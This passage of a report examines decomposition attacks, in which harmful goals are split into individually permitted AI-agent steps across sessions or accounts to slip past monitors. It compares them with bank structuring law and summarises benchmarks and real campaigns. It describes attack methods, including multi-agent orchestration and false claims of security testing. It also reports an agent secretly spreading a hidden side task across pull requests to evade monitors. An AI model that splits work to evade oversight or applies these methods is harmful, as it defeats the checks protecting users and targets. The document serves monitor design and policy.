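# Detecting harmful AI agent plans that are split into many permitted actions

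## The problem, and why banks have met it before

A decomposed plan divides a harmful goal into steps that are each permitted when judged alone. People who misuse AI agents rely on such plans to evade monitoring systems. Criminals use an older version of this method at banks, splitting a large sum of cash into small deposits so that no single deposit triggers a report to the government. Regulators have spent about four decades on rules for adding the deposits back together. People who build monitors for AI agents face much the same task, but with less information.

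An agent is a language model run in a loop that takes actions through tools such as a shell, a browser or email. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), at each step the model reads the conversation so far and writes either text or a tool call, and the tool's output joins the conversation for the next step. A session is one continuous run of this loop with a single context, which is the text the model can read. The next session starts with an empty context, but the agent's effects on the world persist, including files it wrote, database rows it changed and emails it sent.

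A monitor is a system that reads a model's interactions and flags what looks harmful. It is separate from the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. The usual kind is a single-session monitor, a classifier or language model that judges each session without information from any other. A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier sessions or other accounts and uses it in new judgements.

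### How every step can pass

Suppose a company gives its staff an agent for office chores. On Monday an employee asks it to list the files in a shared folder. On Tuesday the agent opens one of them, a configuration file, and on Wednesday it writes a short summary of what it has read. On Thursday it emails the summary to an outside address as a report. The configuration file held passwords, and the passwords have now left the building. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, uses a sequence like this one, spread over four sessions, as a standard case of what session-bound monitors miss. (Azarafrooz works at a security company, Intrinsec AI, which has an interest in the problem.)

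No step in that week is unusual. Offices routinely list files, read them, summarise them and send reports, and a monitor that blocked any of these actions would soon be switched off. The harm lies in the connection between two days, because what the agent sent out on Thursday came from what it read on Tuesday. A monitor that checks only Thursday's actions might still detect a password in the outgoing text. It is much less likely to detect a secret that Wednesday's summary reworded as neutral prose, because nothing in the text then marks it as derived from a protected file. Azarafrooz calls this loss of origin semantic laundering.

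Pramod and colleagues describe the general case as a harmful intent *h* split into requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ, which together are enough to accomplish *h* although no single request is. A monitor that only checks whether each request accomplishes *h* on its own will therefore miss the plan, even though it judges every request correctly. In their harmful examples, *k* ranges from three to thirteen, with a median of seven.

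Real plans often don't fit the formula exactly. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, point out that single steps may still reveal the harm in test sets that researchers adapted from ordinary harmful tasks. For example, inserting rows into a database table is neutral, but a filter will readily refuse a request to insert a backdated row into an audit log. To pass every check, an attacker must keep the action and the revealing detail in separate requests. Some attackers will fail to do this, which is one reason to keep single-session monitors running even where they cannot be enough.

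### Four ways to spread a plan

The attacker can keep all the steps in one session. The monitor then has access to the whole plan if it reads the session as a whole instead of scoring each message separately. Harmless requests between the steps make the pattern harder to see. Pramod and colleagues test for this by giving each gap between the steps of a harmful plan a 50% chance of containing a harmless request.

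The steps can also be spread across several sessions of one user, as in the office example. No single context then holds the whole plan, but the user's name still links the pieces. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) concerns an attacker who breaks a harmful task into harmless questions for a strong model. According to Kothamasu and colleagues, the paper proposes keeping a buffer of each user's latest queries, which a monitor checks for a harmful purpose. They add that the attacker can respond by opening more accounts.

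When a plan is spread over several accounts, its actions also no longer share an account name. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example built for testing. One model holds the full objective and gives narrow tasks to agents under separate accounts, and none of those agents has the objective in its context. The model provider's logs record every session but not which sessions belong together. At this stage, a monitor has to find the campaign, meaning all the sessions and accounts that serve one harmful goal.

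Brown and colleagues describe a similar case, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed in 2025. Attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets around the world, with outside software that split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic recognised the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. According to Azarafrooz, the agent carried out roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the intrusion.

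Finally, an attacker can send the steps to different companies, so that no company has all the logs. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) describes the basic method, in which the attacker pairs a frontier model, which is capable but refuses harmful tasks, with a weaker model that refuses less. The frontier model solves related, harmless problems, and the weak model uses the solutions as examples when solving the harmful one. The frontier model's company sees only the harmless problems and their solutions. Every weak model in the experiment did best in such a pairing, and the pairs also succeeded more often than the frontier models did alone.

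In all these cases, the user or the user's software splits the plan. An agent could also split a plan against the wishes of the people it works for. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Monitors that were only given more of the history failed to catch it, but a stateful monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicion succeeded. The difference matters for design because, if the agent is responsible, the user's identity gives no clue, and parts of one plan may be spread across the sessions of many innocent users. Most of the evidence so far concerns plans split by users.

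### The banks' version

In the United States a bank must file a currency transaction report whenever one person's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. The definition comes from FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026); FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the part of the US Treasury that collects the reports. The Treasury set the figure in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the audit office of the US Congress. It may not stand much longer: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in September 2026 that the department was considering higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). (AML stands for anti-money-laundering.)

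When people know about a threshold, some will try to stay under it. Structuring is splitting cash transactions to avoid a reporting threshold, and FinCEN warns bank customers in a leaflet that this is a crime in itself. Smurfing is structuring carried out through several people or accounts. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) describes it as a way to exploit the blind spots of rule-based systems. An AI agent's plan spread over one user's sessions resembles structuring by one customer, and a plan spread over several accounts resembles smurfing.

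In 1987, the Treasury responded with an aggregation rule, which defines which separate transactions count as one, for whom and over what period. A bank must treat several cash transactions as a single transaction if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The entity is the person or group to whom a bank, or a monitor, attributes the actions it adds up.

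A patient customer can still spread deposits over a fortnight, so banks also run transaction monitoring, searching their records for unusual patterns. The US bank regulators' joint manual for examiners, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, lists typical filters. (The BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind these checks.) One filter looks for cash transactions of around $3,000 that total about $30,000 over 15 days. The manual also describes a bank that discovers its structuring filter flags only cash totals above $10,000 in a day. That filter misses the usual technique of staying slightly below that amount.

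A match produces an alert, a case that the monitor passes on for review or action. Staff look at the customer's history and decide whether to file a suspicious activity report. Banks must file one for transactions that total $5,000 or more if they suspect laundering or an attempt to evade the reporting rules, or if they can find no reasonable explanation for the transactions. Staff therefore have to judge the customer's purpose, whereas for a currency transaction report they only have to add up the amounts.

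FinCEN counted 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports from institutions of all kinds in fiscal 2025. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4 per cent of the currency transaction reports filed from 2014 through 2023. A rule that requires a report for everything above a threshold is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but most of the resulting reports are about people who had a lot of cash for ordinary reasons.

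### Where the comparison is weak

A bank can add up split deposits because they are all amounts of money. Three deposits of $4,000 total $12,000 in any order and at any branch, and the bank can compare that total with a threshold. The steps of an agent's plan differ in kind and have no common unit. To build their test of agent safety, Kothamasu and colleagues catalogued 335 actions that an agent can take in a simulated workplace, such as read, write, delete, query and send, each neutral by itself. Counting the steps does not help much either, since a thousand file reads may be a backup and a single one may be a theft. Neutral steps can combine into a harmful task because each supplies something the next one needs, so Kothamasu and colleagues represent a task as a graph of dependent steps.

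The system of Brown and colleagues gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and sums the highest scores within a group of related requests. This is a reasonable substitute for adding up deposits, but an attacker who splits a plan well can shrink the total suspicion, whereas $12,000 split into three deposits still adds up to $12,000. The suspicion score is only a model's estimate from the text of each step, and the attacker writes much of that text.

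Agent monitors are at a disadvantage to banks in two further ways. Banks must verify the identity of the person who carries out a reportable cash transaction, whereas Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who can open new accounts at will. Banks also gain more from late detection, because money can sometimes be frozen after it has been sent. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN's partners froze about half of the $362.6 million in suspected cyber-fraud that reached its rapid response programme, after the victims had already sent the money. Pramod and colleagues note that data cannot be recalled once an agent has sent it out. A monitor that recognises the plan only afterwards is too late to prevent that loss.

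### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Four measures describe how well a monitor does. The figures in this table are invented, for a monitor that has judged 10,000 sessions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful sessions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless sessions | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| All sessions | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags (40 of 50, or 80 per cent). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags (199 of 9,950, or 2 per cent). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful (40 of 239, or about 17 per cent). The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful (50 of 10,000, or 0.5 per cent).

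Precision is the share of a reviewer's alerts that are about harmful work, here one in six, and it depends heavily on the base rate. Harmful examples make up half of the main decomposition set that Pramod and colleagues use. On such a set, the same monitor would reach a precision of about 98 per cent with the same recall and FPR. They note that misuse is rare in the real world but common in any benchmark made to study it. They therefore report recall at a fixed limit on the FPR and leave out scores that shift with the share of harmful cases.

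The four measures also depend on whether one counts sessions, users or campaigns. Suppose that the 9,950 harmless sessions in the table came from 199 harmless users, with fifty sessions each. An FPR of 2 per cent per session means 199 false alarms, and if each fell on a different user, the monitor would have flagged every harmless user. Suppose too that the 50 harmful sessions formed five campaigns of ten. Recall per campaign would be 80 per cent if the ten missed sessions made up one whole campaign, but 100 per cent if they were spread across all five. Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught when the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, but they measure false positives per conversation. Both choices are sensible, but estimating how many innocent users would meet a refusal also requires knowing how many conversations each user holds.

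## Measuring what step-by-step checks miss

### Where the idea came from

Researchers described the problem before language models could do much work as agents. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) called the method a mosaic prompt. Their example is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Its individual functions can be harmless, so someone who knows how they fit together can request them in separate conversations and then combine them. The paper concludes that no filter can guarantee safety without severely limiting the model's usefulness, and that companies should treat misuse as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users. It supports this with theory and examples but does not measure how often the method works.

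*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) supplied the name "decomposition attack" and a way to measure how much information such an attack leaks. In the experiment, a small attacking model breaks a forbidden question into subquestions, asks them of a larger model behind a safety filter, and works out the answer from the replies. The questions, on hazardous biology and chemistry, are multiple-choice, so one can read off the probability that the attacking model gives to the right answer before the attack (*p*₀) and after it (*p*₁). The leakage is *p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀). The logarithm alone would treat a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 like a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by *p*₁ makes the larger rise count a hundred times as much.

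On the biology questions, with Mistral 7B as the attacker, dividing the question leaked 0.95 on this scale. An automated jailbreak, which keeps rewording the forbidden question until the larger model complies, leaked 0.43. The jailbreak also triggered the filter more often, with 1.15 flags per attack compared with 0.34 for division. Division outperformed the jailbreak in all four comparisons, though one of the differences could be due to chance.

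In the same year, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that the pieces need not come from one model. Besides the method described earlier, in which a weak model invents related problems, they tried a simpler one, in which a frontier model writes an ordinary program and a weak model then adds a security flaw to it. In 300 examples, Claude 3 Opus alone never produced the flawed program, Llama 2 70B alone did so in 2 per cent, and the two together did so in 43 per cent. When Llama handled both steps, its rate was only 3.3 per cent, so almost all of the gain came from the stronger model's skill rather than from splitting the task. These rates are rough because GPT-4 judged the outputs and another model wrote the test questions. A company that tested only its own model would call each of these models safe.

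*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), a retitled version of the paper that proposed keeping a buffer of each user's queries, found that splitting up harmful questions made the most difference for the models that refused most. GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3 per cent of fifty harmful biology questions when asked directly, and 45 to 51 per cent when a weak model split them up. OpenAI's o3-mini, which already answered 78 per cent correctly when asked directly, gained only a few points. GPT-5's gain is overstated, because refusals counted as wrong answers and random guessing on multiple-choice questions would score well above 1.3 per cent.

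### DecompBench

These experiments concern answers and snippets of code. Kothamasu and colleagues built a test set called DecompBench to find out what happens when agents act. They wrote 101 harmful plans by hand, in eight categories such as data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. Software filled in the steps with actions from their catalogue, a language model discarded implausible combinations, and another model turned the rest into 253 tasks in plain English. The tasks take place in a simulated company with a code repository, a database, file storage and a chat service. Given only each task and a description of the company, GPT-4o then divided the tasks as an attacker might, producing 1,522 steps, about six per task.

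The test is fair only if the steps are harmless when judged alone. Three guard models, classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe, judged every step without access to the full task or the neighbouring steps. They labelled between 96.5 and 97.3 per cent of the steps harmless. A person who checked 150 of the steps agreed with each guard at least 94.7 per cent of the time. The flagged steps still matter, because a task has several steps and one flag may be enough to expose it. Each guard flagged roughly 41 to 53 steps. If every flagged step belonged to a different task, a guard would have flagged a step in 16 to 21 per cent of the tasks.

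Seven agents attempted each harmful task both as a single prompt and as a series of steps, given in order with a new session for each. A task counted as refused if the agent declined any step. Full success meant meeting every condition on a checklist, such as a particular row being in the database. Software alone checked about three-quarters of these conditions, and GPT-4o helped judge the rest.

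| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, divided | Full success, whole | Full success, divided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

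Six of the seven agents refused 88.3 to 96.4 per cent of the whole tasks but only 5.5 to 16.6 per cent of the divided ones. Dividing the tasks raised their rate of full success from at most 2.8 per cent to between 42.7 and 68.3 per cent. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused few tasks in either form.

The agents still failed at many divided tasks, but refusals made up only 2.8 to 32.1 per cent of those failures across the seven agents. In the rest, the agent attempted the task but made a mistake, such as sending a malformed command to a service, failing to find the right table, or misreading a value that an earlier step had saved. In one task, the agent had to forge records that blended in with real ones, but it copied the real records' identifiers, which left obvious duplicates. In 57 per cent of GPT-5-mini's non-refusal failures, the first error came in the last third of the steps,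 when much of the plan was already complete.

Such errors are poor protection because an attacker can notice a failed step and repeat it, and agents make fewer mistakes as they improve. The count of execution errors may be somewhat too high, because Kothamasu and colleagues included every failure without an explicit refusal, even if the agent quietly avoided a suspicious step. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 refused more divided tasks than the other agents and completed fewer than most of them, which might reflect such caution. But Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the lower success to overthinking, based on their reading of the run records. They ran each of these two agents only once.

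Dividing a task also makes it easier to complete, apart from its effect on refusals. Qwen3-Coder-30B shows this most clearly because it rarely refused. Of the tasks it did not refuse, it completed about 21 per cent when they were whole and about 33 per cent when they were divided. Easier work probably explains part of the rise in success for the other agents too, so the refusal columns are the better measure of lost protection.

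The drop in refusals also depends on the test set. Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, one of the adapted test sets in which single steps may still reveal the harm. GPT-5-mini refused 46 per cent of those tasks when they were given whole and 24.4 per cent when they were divided, a much smaller drop than on DecompBench. The DecompBench results therefore apply to attackers who divide their plans well.

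### Neutral wording and separate sessions

DecompBench compares whole tasks that state their goal openly with steps that are worded neutrally and arrive in separate sessions. Someone choosing a monitor needs to know how much the wording and the separation each affect the results, because a monitor with a longer memory can connect the sessions but still has to infer the goal from neutral wording.

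Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, kept the steps the same and varied only their delivery. They split two harmful goals, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, into steps by hand. Nine models received the steps in a single prompt, over successive turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions. In separate sessions, an agent received at most the earlier results it needed, without the conversation that produced them. Each combination of model, goal and delivery had 20 runs, for 1,080 in total. A language model scored the results against a list of components, and a run counted as a success if it produced at least half of them.

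The average success rate was 18.7 per cent when every step was visible in one prompt, 26 per cent when the steps were spread over several turns, and 37.4 per cent when they were spread over separate sessions. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures as the steps moved further apart. Splitting the steps across sessions therefore doubled the success rate compared with a single prompt, a far smaller effect than the one in DecompBench.

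The averages do not show the large differences between models. Division did not meaningfully help against gemini-2.5-pro or gpt-5.4. GPT-5.6-sol, which completed almost half of the divided tasks in DecompBench, produced none of the components of the incendiary device under any form of delivery. The only points its phishing runs earned were for leaving demonstration labels off pages and emails, although it had produced neither, so the scoring was evidently loose in places. Isak and Dressman also call the 50 per cent threshold a convention. The experiment shows that separation can matter, but it used only two goals and one hand-made division of each, so the exact rates would probably change with other goals.

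Isak and Dressman also tested monitors on data from these attacks. A monitor that judged each session separately had a recall of 44.6 per cent. They use this result as a baseline for a detector that keeps a record of each user.

Steinberg and Gal (2026) found a similar pattern in software development. In *MOSAIC-Bench*, they gave coding agents sequences of three routine work tickets that together introduce a security flaw. The attacker writes the tickets, and the agent has no hint of a harmful purpose. A program then attacks the finished software to check whether the flaw can be exploited. Across 199 sequences, nine agents produced exploitable software 53 to 86 per cent of the time and refused only twice in all. When four of the agents were asked openly for the same flaw, they produced it in at most 20.4 per cent of cases. Claude models mostly refused that request, while OpenAI's mostly wrote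 a secure version. Steinberg and Gal kept only about half of their candidate sequences after screening them for plausibility and for whether they worked, so these rates apply to selected attacks.

Steinberg and Gal then let the agents remember the earlier tickets. GPT 5.3's rate fell by 22.6 points, Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.4 and GPT 5.4's by 2, while the Gemini and Kimi agents' rates hardly changed. Steinberg and Gal conclude that memory closes about half of the gap between divided and open requests, but in their results for the four agents with an open-request comparison, it closes between 4 and 35 per cent of each agent's gap.

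An agent working on a ticket is not looking for an attack, so a dedicated monitor with the same memory might do better. However, AI code reviewers that were given all three changes together and told to do an ordinary review still approved an average of 24.8 per cent of the exploitable results. To catch a decomposed plan, a monitor must both see the actions together and recognise their combined effect.

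### What real attackers have done

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the espionage campaign mentioned earlier, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers' software assigned tasks such as scanning for weaknesses or testing a password, tracked the attack, and collected results across sessions. Human operators mainly chose targets and approved the riskier steps. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

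Execution errors hindered these attackers too. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

The campaign is good evidence that capable attackers divide their plans, but it doesn't show how much the division helped. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences, and that claim alone may have been enough to make the model comply. Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained, with thousands of requests at its peak, several per second. A slower campaign would not have stood out for that reason. Anthropic does not say how many accounts were used, how many requests were refused or how long detection took, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of the activity its checks stopped. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques,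 lists the campaign in its public database, but the entry draws on Anthropic's account and is not independent confirmation.

In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published a study of attackers' prompt logs, which coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave on the user's computer. Talos found attackers splitting risky work across sessions and files, and judged this an effective way to get past the models' safeguards. Simpler methods also worked. One of the most common was to claim ownership of the target system, which attackers often didn't have to prove.

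The study's clearest example of a divided task is Hephaestus, a toolkit that used more than a dozen agents with narrow roles, none of which had the whole objective. Its operators broke into several systems, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models objected. In another case, a model that judged each request as it arrived began to resist an operator who was building a tool to flood websites with traffic, but only after it had supplied a working version.

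Talos had these logs because the attackers accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. The collection is therefore missing people who hide their tracks well, who are presumably also better at dividing a plan. Talos also says it often could not tell whether someone was attacking a system or testing it for a client. The logs record whether a model complied, but not whether the provider's monitors raised an alert without the attacker knowing.

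### How common such campaigns are

Nobody has published a base rate for decomposed plans, and one cannot be derived from this evidence. In DecompBench and in Isak and Dressman's delivery experiment, every task is harmful and the researchers chose to divide it, so the results show how often an agent complies once a harmful task has been divided. Neither experiment includes innocent users, so the false positive rate is also unknown from this evidence.

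The observed cases have the opposite weakness, since they are real but the total they come from is unknown. Talos does not state how many logs or attackers it studied, so readers cannot calculate what share of even those attackers split their tasks. A provider's count of detected campaigns depends on how many exist and what share its monitors catch, and that share is unknown. One detected campaign may be one of two if the monitors catch half of them, or one of a hundred if they catch 1 per cent. Recall measured in the laboratory is a weak substitute for that share, because researchers' test attacks may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

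Banks have not solved this problem either, because their suspicious activity reports leave out any structuring that nobody noticed. An AI provider could do somewhat better by reviewing the full histories of a random sample of users, including those its monitors never flagged. But if one user in 100,000 were running a decomposed plan, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 histories to expect to find one such user, and they might still not recognise the plan if the rest of it were in other accounts.

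## Deciding what counts as a violation

A series of permitted steps is a violation only if a written rule makes it one, so anyone building a monitor has to start with the rule. Azarafrooz wrote seven short policies for a set of simulated attacks. Each policy covers one kind of agent and has a scope and a list of prohibitions. For example, a deployment agent may follow its written procedures but may not touch live systems without approval. Azarafrooz then matched attacks to policies so that the step achieving the attacker's goal breaks the policy, while the earlier steps look like legitimate work.

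That is a final-harm rule. A provider could also write a component rule, which forbids gathering the parts of something harmful, or an evasion rule, which forbids dividing work to avoid checks. US law on cash has a rough equivalent of each.

| Rule | Example for an agent | Nearest equivalent for cash | What someone has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final harm | Sending stolen passwords out | Laundering money | The harmful act |
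| Component | Obtaining every part of a phishing kit | A daily total above $10,000, which requires a report but carries no penalty | What the user has obtained |
| Evasion | Dividing a task to get it past a monitor | Structuring | Why the user divided it |

A final-harm rule is the easiest to defend to users, since nobody breaks it by listing files or writing a summary. But it applies late, and in the office example the monitor could act only on Thursday, as the passwords were leaving. Sometimes the harm never appears in the agent's logs. Only 19 of Azarafrooz's 26 types of attack include a message that carries out the attacker's objective. In a mosaic attack, which Azarafrooz classes as pure reconnaissance, the attacker asks many harmless questions and works out a company's organisation chart or database layout from the answers.

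A component rule can apply earlier, and it still works if the user assembles the parts elsewhere, but the parts usually have ordinary uses. An evasion rule avoids that problem because it depends on why the plan was divided rather than on the parts themselves. Congress chose this approach for people who split cash transactions to evade reporting requirements.

### Why Congress made splitting a crime

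The Bank Secrecy Act let the Treasury require cash reports from both banks and their customers, but the Treasury required them only from banks. A customer who split a large sum into small deposits therefore broke no reporting duty. Courts in several appellate circuits did not treat such splitting as a crime, which made it hard to prosecute people who laundered drug money this way, according to *Structuring*, an archived page from a U.S. Department of Justice manual for prosecutors.

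Congress closed the gap in October 1986 with section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code. The section prohibits structuring a transaction, or helping or attempting to structure one, "for the purpose of evading" a reporting requirement, even if the money itself is legal. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or if the offence is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

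FinCEN (2025), in answers to banks' questions, restates the regulatory definition of the offence, which covers one or more cash transactions, in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, in any manner. The total need not exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day, so a person who spreads cash over five banks can commit the offence even if none of the banks could have noticed. Since almost any use of cash fits this description, whether it is an offence depends on its purpose.

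Section 5324 also takes its reporting threshold from the reporting rules, including temporary orders for particular areas. In March 2025, one such order lowered the cash-reporting threshold to $200 for money-services businesses, such as money transmitters and check cashers, in parts of California and Texas. The threshold rose to $1,000 that September, according to BDO (2026), an accounting and consulting firm. Someone who split $900 into smaller transactions at those businesses in April to evade the order was structuring, though in most of the country the same split would not have evaded any reporting requirement.

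### What a person has to know

The 1986 law did not make clear whether people had to know that splitting was illegal to be convicted of it. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), but its ruling applied for only a few months.

In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 debt playing blackjack at a casino in Reno. A week later he came back with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque for the full amount without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. Banks also have to report large cash transactions, so Ratzlaf bought several cheques from different banks, each for less than $10,000. According to the dissenting opinion, he and his wife tried to buy two cheques at some banks but cancelled when staff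 told them this would require a report.

The government never claimed that the cash came from crime. Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the reports and had split the money to avoid them. The court still overturned his conviction, by five votes to four, because the jury had not had to find that he knew the splitting was unlawful. The majority based its decision on another section of the law, which punished only people who violated these rules "willfully". It reasoned that this word would add nothing if intending to evade reports were enough to convict.

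The majority also argued that people can split cash transactions for reasons that are not sinister. One example is a shopkeeper who brings $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce her risk of a tax audit. Others might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The court cited its own remark from 1873 that a person could legally avoid a tax on cheques of twenty dollars or more by paying with two ten-dollar cheques.

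The four dissenting judges replied that splitting cash to evade the reports was already wilful in the usual legal sense. They saw no unfair surprise, because anyone who does this must know that the government regulates cash. In the majority's favour on that point, the Treasury had proposed making banks tell customers about the offence but withdrew the proposal in 1989.

The ruling damaged many pending cases, because investigators had generally not collected evidence of what defendants knew about the law. Congress responded within the year with an amendment that took effect that September. Representative Neal of North Carolina told the House that the government would then only have to prove an intent to evade the reporting requirements, according to the Congressional Record's *General Leave* (1994). At the hearing, the government had conceded that the shopkeeper in the court's example would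 be open to prosecution under its reading of the law. Her conduct is now a crime because Congress adopted that reading.

Congress kept the requirement of purpose but dropped that of legal knowledge. Purpose is easier to prove from what people do. If a buyer cancels a purchase just after hearing that it will be reported, it is hard to find an innocent reason, but the cancellation is little evidence of whether the buyer has heard of section 5324.

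### Amounts just below the threshold

Bank staff see amounts and dates, and have to infer the purpose. In October 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators said that transactions at or near $10,000 are not enough by themselves to require a suspicious activity report. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer designed the transactions to evade reporting. This was already the law, and the regulators said they were not changing any requirement. John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible for financial intelligence, said in the FinCEN (2025) announcement that reports should be useful to law enforcement instead of "overwhelming the system with noise".

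Banks still have to look for structuring, and FinCEN lets them use suitably tailored automated monitoring. A filter for deposits just below $10,000 can therefore produce an alert, but the bank must report the customer only if staff find further grounds for suspicion. Suppose a café deposits $9,500 every Friday because it takes in that much cash each week. Another customer arrives with $12,000, learns that the bank must report a cash deposit that large, and deposits only $9,000. The two deposits are close in size, but only the second customer has given the bank a reason to suspect evasion.

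In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger reform that would let institutions concentrate their anti-money-laundering work on higher-risk areas. The proposal would also reserve enforcement for significant or systemic failures, according to BDO, and institutions would have about a year to comply once it became final. It was still a proposal in late October, when Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. The proposal does not include the higher cash threshold that the Treasury is considering, according to Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*. A higher threshold would change which splits could count as evasion, but the purpose test would remain because it is in a statute that FinCEN cannot rewrite.

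### An evasion rule for AI agents

An AI provider could adapt the cash definition for its usage policy, for example by forbidding users to divide work, in any manner and across any number of sessions or accounts, for the purpose of evading a safety check. The provider could change its monitors without rewriting the rule, just as section 5324 still applies when the threshold changes. It could also act against a user without first proving which harm the user was working towards. The prohibitions that Azarafrooz lists for the seven agents include no such rule, so that test set gives no evidence on how well a monitor could enforce one.

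The main difficulty is that users of AI agents don't know where the limit is. The $10,000 threshold is public, which is partly why a run of $9,500 deposits is suspicious. A monitor's threshold is usually a secret score, so an attacker cannot aim just below it and leave the same trace. Users mostly learn about a safety check when the agent refuses something. The nearest equivalent to Ratzlaf's cancelled purchases is therefore a user who asks for a whole task, is refused, and then asks for the same task in pieces.

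That evidence is useful but far from complete. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and an honest user may well respond by asking for less at a time. A careful attacker never asks for the whole task, and the pieces seldom cause a refusal, as the DecompBench results showed. An evasion rule would therefore mostly catch people who are careless or who first asked openly for the whole task.

The provider could at least avoid the dispute over notice by stating in the refusal message that dividing the request to get around the refusal breaks the usage policy. A user who divided the request anyway would have little excuse. The message could also offer a way to appeal, so that a user with a legitimate need could do that instead of experimenting with wording. Both additions would take almost no effort.

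An evasion rule also depends on a person's purpose. If an agent splits a plan against its user's wishes, the user hasn't evaded anything, so the provider needs another basis for stopping the agent. The provider can use a final-harm or component rule, because neither depends on what the user wanted.

### A developer who divides work

A developer adding user accounts to a shop's website might have one agent change the database, another build the login page, and a third write the password-reset email, each in a fresh session. This work looks much like a harmful plan split into permitted actions if a monitor checks only the pattern of sessions.

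Dividing a task lets several agents work at the same time and gives each less to keep track of. Agents also tend to do better on smaller tasks, as the results for Qwen3-Coder-30B suggested. Isak and Dressman describe the most capable AI deployments as groups of specialised agents that delegate to one another. A rule against any division of tasks would therefore forbid the normal way of using these systems.

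The developer is innocent under an evasion rule because none of these reasons concerns a safety check. FinCEN's answer on near-threshold deposits suggests that the pattern may justify a look at the history but is not enough for a finding against the user. Azarafrooz's test set contains similar harmless cases, which count as false alarms if flagged. In these cases, parallel agents each receive half of an instruction, and the halves look like coordination only when read together.

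The case is harder if the developer's company deliberately keeps the product's purpose out of every session because that purpose is a trade secret. The company is then hiding the whole plan from the provider, much as the depositor who fears burglars hides a total from the government. Under current cash-reporting law, that depositor is guilty if the aim was to prevent the report, whatever the reason for preventing it. A usage policy with the same wording could also apply to the company if it knew that a safety monitor would read the sessions and divided the work to hide the plan from that monitor.

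The provider could narrow the rule to evasion that serves a forbidden goal. This would clear the company, but the provider would then have to prove the goal, and an evasion rule was attractive mainly because it avoided the need for that proof. A better solution is to vary the consequence, as section 5324 does when it doubles the maximum sentence for structuring that accompanies another crime. The provider might ask a question or issue a warning if there is no sign of a harmful goal, and close the account if there is.

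An evasion rule can do little alone. A monitor that flags work only when it finds evidence of evasion would clear the innocent developer, but it would also clear the attackers' tickets in Steinberg and Gal's experiment, which read like routine development work.

### What users obtain and what they say

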